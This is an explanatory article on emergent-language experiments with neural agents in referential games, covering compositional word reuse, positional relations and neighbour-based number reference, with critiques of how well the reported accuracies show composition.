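The results for coloured shapes are the most relevant. Naming only the colour would give about 28% accuracy, by the formula for the single-attribute ceiling, adjusted because no distractor fits the whole phrase. Agents that skipped the Decompose step did no better. Leaving out one of the four attributes would limit accuracy to about 93%, so agents with 99% accuracy must have conveyed all four. Their word match of 1.00 shows that they used one word for each value.

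The agents trained only on single concepts had never sent or received a message of more than one word, yet they chose the right shape 81% of the time when the messages had four words.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that produced symbols with the Gumbel-Softmax method, and others that rounded their messages to strings of zeros and ones. The Gumbel-Softmax agents reached 99% accuracy on Thing, but their word match was only 0.23. Naming three of the five attributes would be enough for about 99% accuracy, so the agents did not need to give a full description. On coloured shapes, the Gumbel-Softmax agents were right 23% of the time and the rounding agents 41%. Training in two steps did not consistently help these agents.

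### What the method depends on

The number of targets in the Decompose step matters most. With one target instead of two, the codebook agents' scores for compositionality on Thing fell almost to chance. This agrees with the argument about the blue circle, since a single object doesn't show which of its properties the word should name.

The second step is less demanding, but its best results for images also used 20 targets. With a single target, as in an ordinary referential game, the results for Thing did not change. On coloured shapes, accuracy dropped from 99% to 70%, and the word match from 1.00 to 0.88. Agents that named colour and shape perfectly but left out position would score about 75%, so the accuracy no longer shows that the agents conveyed everything. On COCO, accuracy rose from 65% to 92%, while the word match fell from 0.64 to 0.36. It was apparently easier for the agents to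 communicate about other details of a single photograph than to name the objects in it.

The codebook had exactly as many words as there were concepts, but this was not strictly necessary. On the ten MNIST digits, one version of the codebook used only ten of its 20 words. With 15 words, the same version failed, using only four and reaching 34% accuracy. A second version, designed to keep every word in use, remained accurate but developed synonyms, and its word match fell to 0.84 with 15 words and 0.67 with 20. Message length mattered more than codebook size. Accuracy and compositionality were both highest when a message had as many words as the phrase had concepts, and declined when messages were longer.

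The QR-code results show that learning separate words first does not always lead agents to reuse them in phrases. In one example, two objects differed only in being ceramic or leather, but their messages had no words in common. After the Decompose step, the word match was 0.52. Further training on whole phrases raised accuracy from 48% to 95% but lowered the word match to 0.17. The agents abandoned their partly reusable words because other messages won more rounds.

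### Did composition emerge, or did the researchers build it in?

Carmeli and colleagues have a reasonable case that the agents achieved compositional generalisation themselves. The agents settled on their words by playing the game, without being told which vector should mean "blue". They also described phrases that had not occurred in the Compose step, in some cases without any training on phrases. The agents used for comparison also had vocabularies and message lengths chosen to suit the data, so these settings alone do not explain the difference. The researchers compare their method to scaffolding in developmental psychology, in which a child masters a simple task before a harder one.

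But the experimenters decided what the parts would be. When they showed the sender 20 objects that had only the colour blue in common, they had already separated colour from shape for it. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a basic set of concepts, and say that the next task is for the sender to find groups of similar images by itself.

The design also supplies the rule for combining words. The program automatically selects the nearest words and the experimenters specify how many, so the sender does not have to learn that a phrase consists of a colour word and a shape word. The agents instead learn to arrange their image vectors so that the nearest words are the right ones.

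The test may also have been easier than it appears. The researchers kept the test phrases out of the Compose step, but split the data for the Decompose step at random. So the agents had probably seen yellow squares before, as examples of "yellow" or of "square", even if they never had to describe one completely. A stricter test would keep yellow squares out of both steps.

So the experiment is good evidence that networks can recombine words they have learned separately, but much weaker evidence that agents would discover the parts in a game that did not isolate them.

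### When a list of properties is not enough

The codebook's messages are unordered and cannot repeat a word. Carmeli and colleagues note that this prevents the agents from describing the number 11. The lack of order would also make it hard to distinguish a triangle above a square from a square above a triangle, since the words "triangle", "square" and "above" fit both. The two captions in a Winoground pair likewise share the same words and differ only in their order. The agents could use separate words for an upper triangle and a lower triangle, but then they would not be reusing one word for triangles.

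Few experiments test whether agents can mark which object has which role, for example by word order. The survey *Emergent Language* found only two studies of syntax in the languages that agents invent.

Feng, An and Lu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, used pictures of two white shapes on a black background, so the agents could not tell the shapes apart by colour. Five possible shapes and four relations (right, top right, top and top left) gave 100 arrangements. The agents trained on 80 of them with 32 candidates per round, then were tested on the other 20 with 20 candidates.

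The researchers trained three groups of agents. The first group saw one fixed picture of each arrangement. The second saw newly generated pictures, but the sender and the receiver always had the same picture of the target. For the third group, the target's size, rotation and position differed between the sender's picture and the receiver's. The researchers then tested all three groups with different pictures for the sender and the receiver. Only the third group did well, with an average accuracy of nearly 80%.

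The single-attribute ceiling has an equivalent for arrangements. The next table assumes that the 20 test arrangements were chosen at random and that each candidate showed a different one.

| What the message names | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two shapes | 57% |
| The two shapes and the line they lie on | 92% |
| The two shapes, the line, and which shape is where | 100% |

Agents with an accuracy of nearly 80% must have conveyed more than the two shapes. But they could have reached that accuracy without ever indicating which shape was on top. When the target is a triangle above a square, the order matters only if a square above a triangle is also among the candidates, and with random arrangements it usually isn't.

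Feng and colleagues also trained a new network to identify the arrangement from the sender's message alone. It was right 90.8% of the time on the 20 unseen arrangements, compared with about 32% for messages from the other two groups. This is better evidence that the messages carried the information, but a network could again reach about 92% with messages that left out the roles.

Their Object Placement task is more informative. A new receiver moves two shapes around a three-by-three grid until they match the arrangement in the sender's picture. If the messages did not specify which shape goes where, the receiver could try one order and then the other, but it would need extra moves. Receivers ended up performing as well as others given the true arrangement directly, and needed about as few moves, so the messages probably conveyed roles. But the task used arrangements from the sender's training,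 so it does not show that the sender could mark roles in new ones.

Feng and colleagues gave some agents image encoders that had already learned to treat pictures of the same arrangement as alike. These agents did well in training but still did poorly on new arrangements. The researchers suggest that the encoders represented the two agents' pictures so similarly that the messages did not have to be abstract.

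A direct test would always include the reversed arrangement among the candidates. If the target is a triangle above a square, one distractor should be a square above a triangle. A language that leaves out roles could then win at most half the rounds, provided the two shapes differ.

### Pointing to a number by its neighbours

In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) designed a game in which the sender cannot name the target because it doesn't see it. The receiver sees a long sequence of different numbers between 0 and 59. The sender sees only five neighbouring places in that sequence, with a blank where the target is, so it might see 4, 3, a blank, 16 and 13. It could then send a message meaning "the number after 3", and the receiver would find 3 in the full sequence and pick the next number from five candidates. Messages had three symbols from an alphabet of 26.

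All 16 pairs of agents were right more than 98% of the time. To find out how, Lipinski and colleagues measured which symbols occurred unusually often with which numbers and positions. They found that a quarter of the pairs used messages with one part for a number and another for a position. In one language, 7 at the start of a message meant "two to the right of" and 0 2 meant the number 18, so 7 0 2 meant "two to the right of 18".

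Most pairs also had special messages for targets at or near the ends of the sequence. One pair sent 11 11 11 when the target came first. These positions made up only 1 to 2% of the data, and Lipinski and colleagues argue that a fixed message is more efficient than a composed one for such rare cases.

They tested their interpretation by writing messages themselves and giving them to the receivers. Chance was 20%.

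| Type of message | Average accuracy | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message for a place near either end | 90% | 94% |
| Whole message for a number in a certain position | 36% | 37% |
| Part for a number, with the position part blanked | 22% | 28% |
| Part for a number and part for a position | 30% | 78% |

In the best pair, the receiver understood most of the messages that the researchers had put together from parts. This is stronger evidence of recombination than accuracy in the game, because it shows that the receiver responded to the position part as expected. But the average of 30% is not far above chance. The researchers may have misread some parts, or the meaning of a part may have depended on the rest of the message.

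The 98% accuracy is weak evidence of composition, because the agents could win every round with a very simple language. The sender could name the number just left of the target, and use one special message when the target comes first. The receiver would only have to know that the target comes right after the named number. This language needs only 61 messages and no word for any position.

Experimenters could prevent this shortcut by showing the sender only one neighbour, in a randomly chosen position. The sender would then have to convey both the number and its position. Sixty numbers and four positions would give 240 possible descriptions, few enough for the agents to memorise a separate message for each. To detect memorisation, the experimenters would also have to hold out some pairings of number and position, as they do with red spheres.
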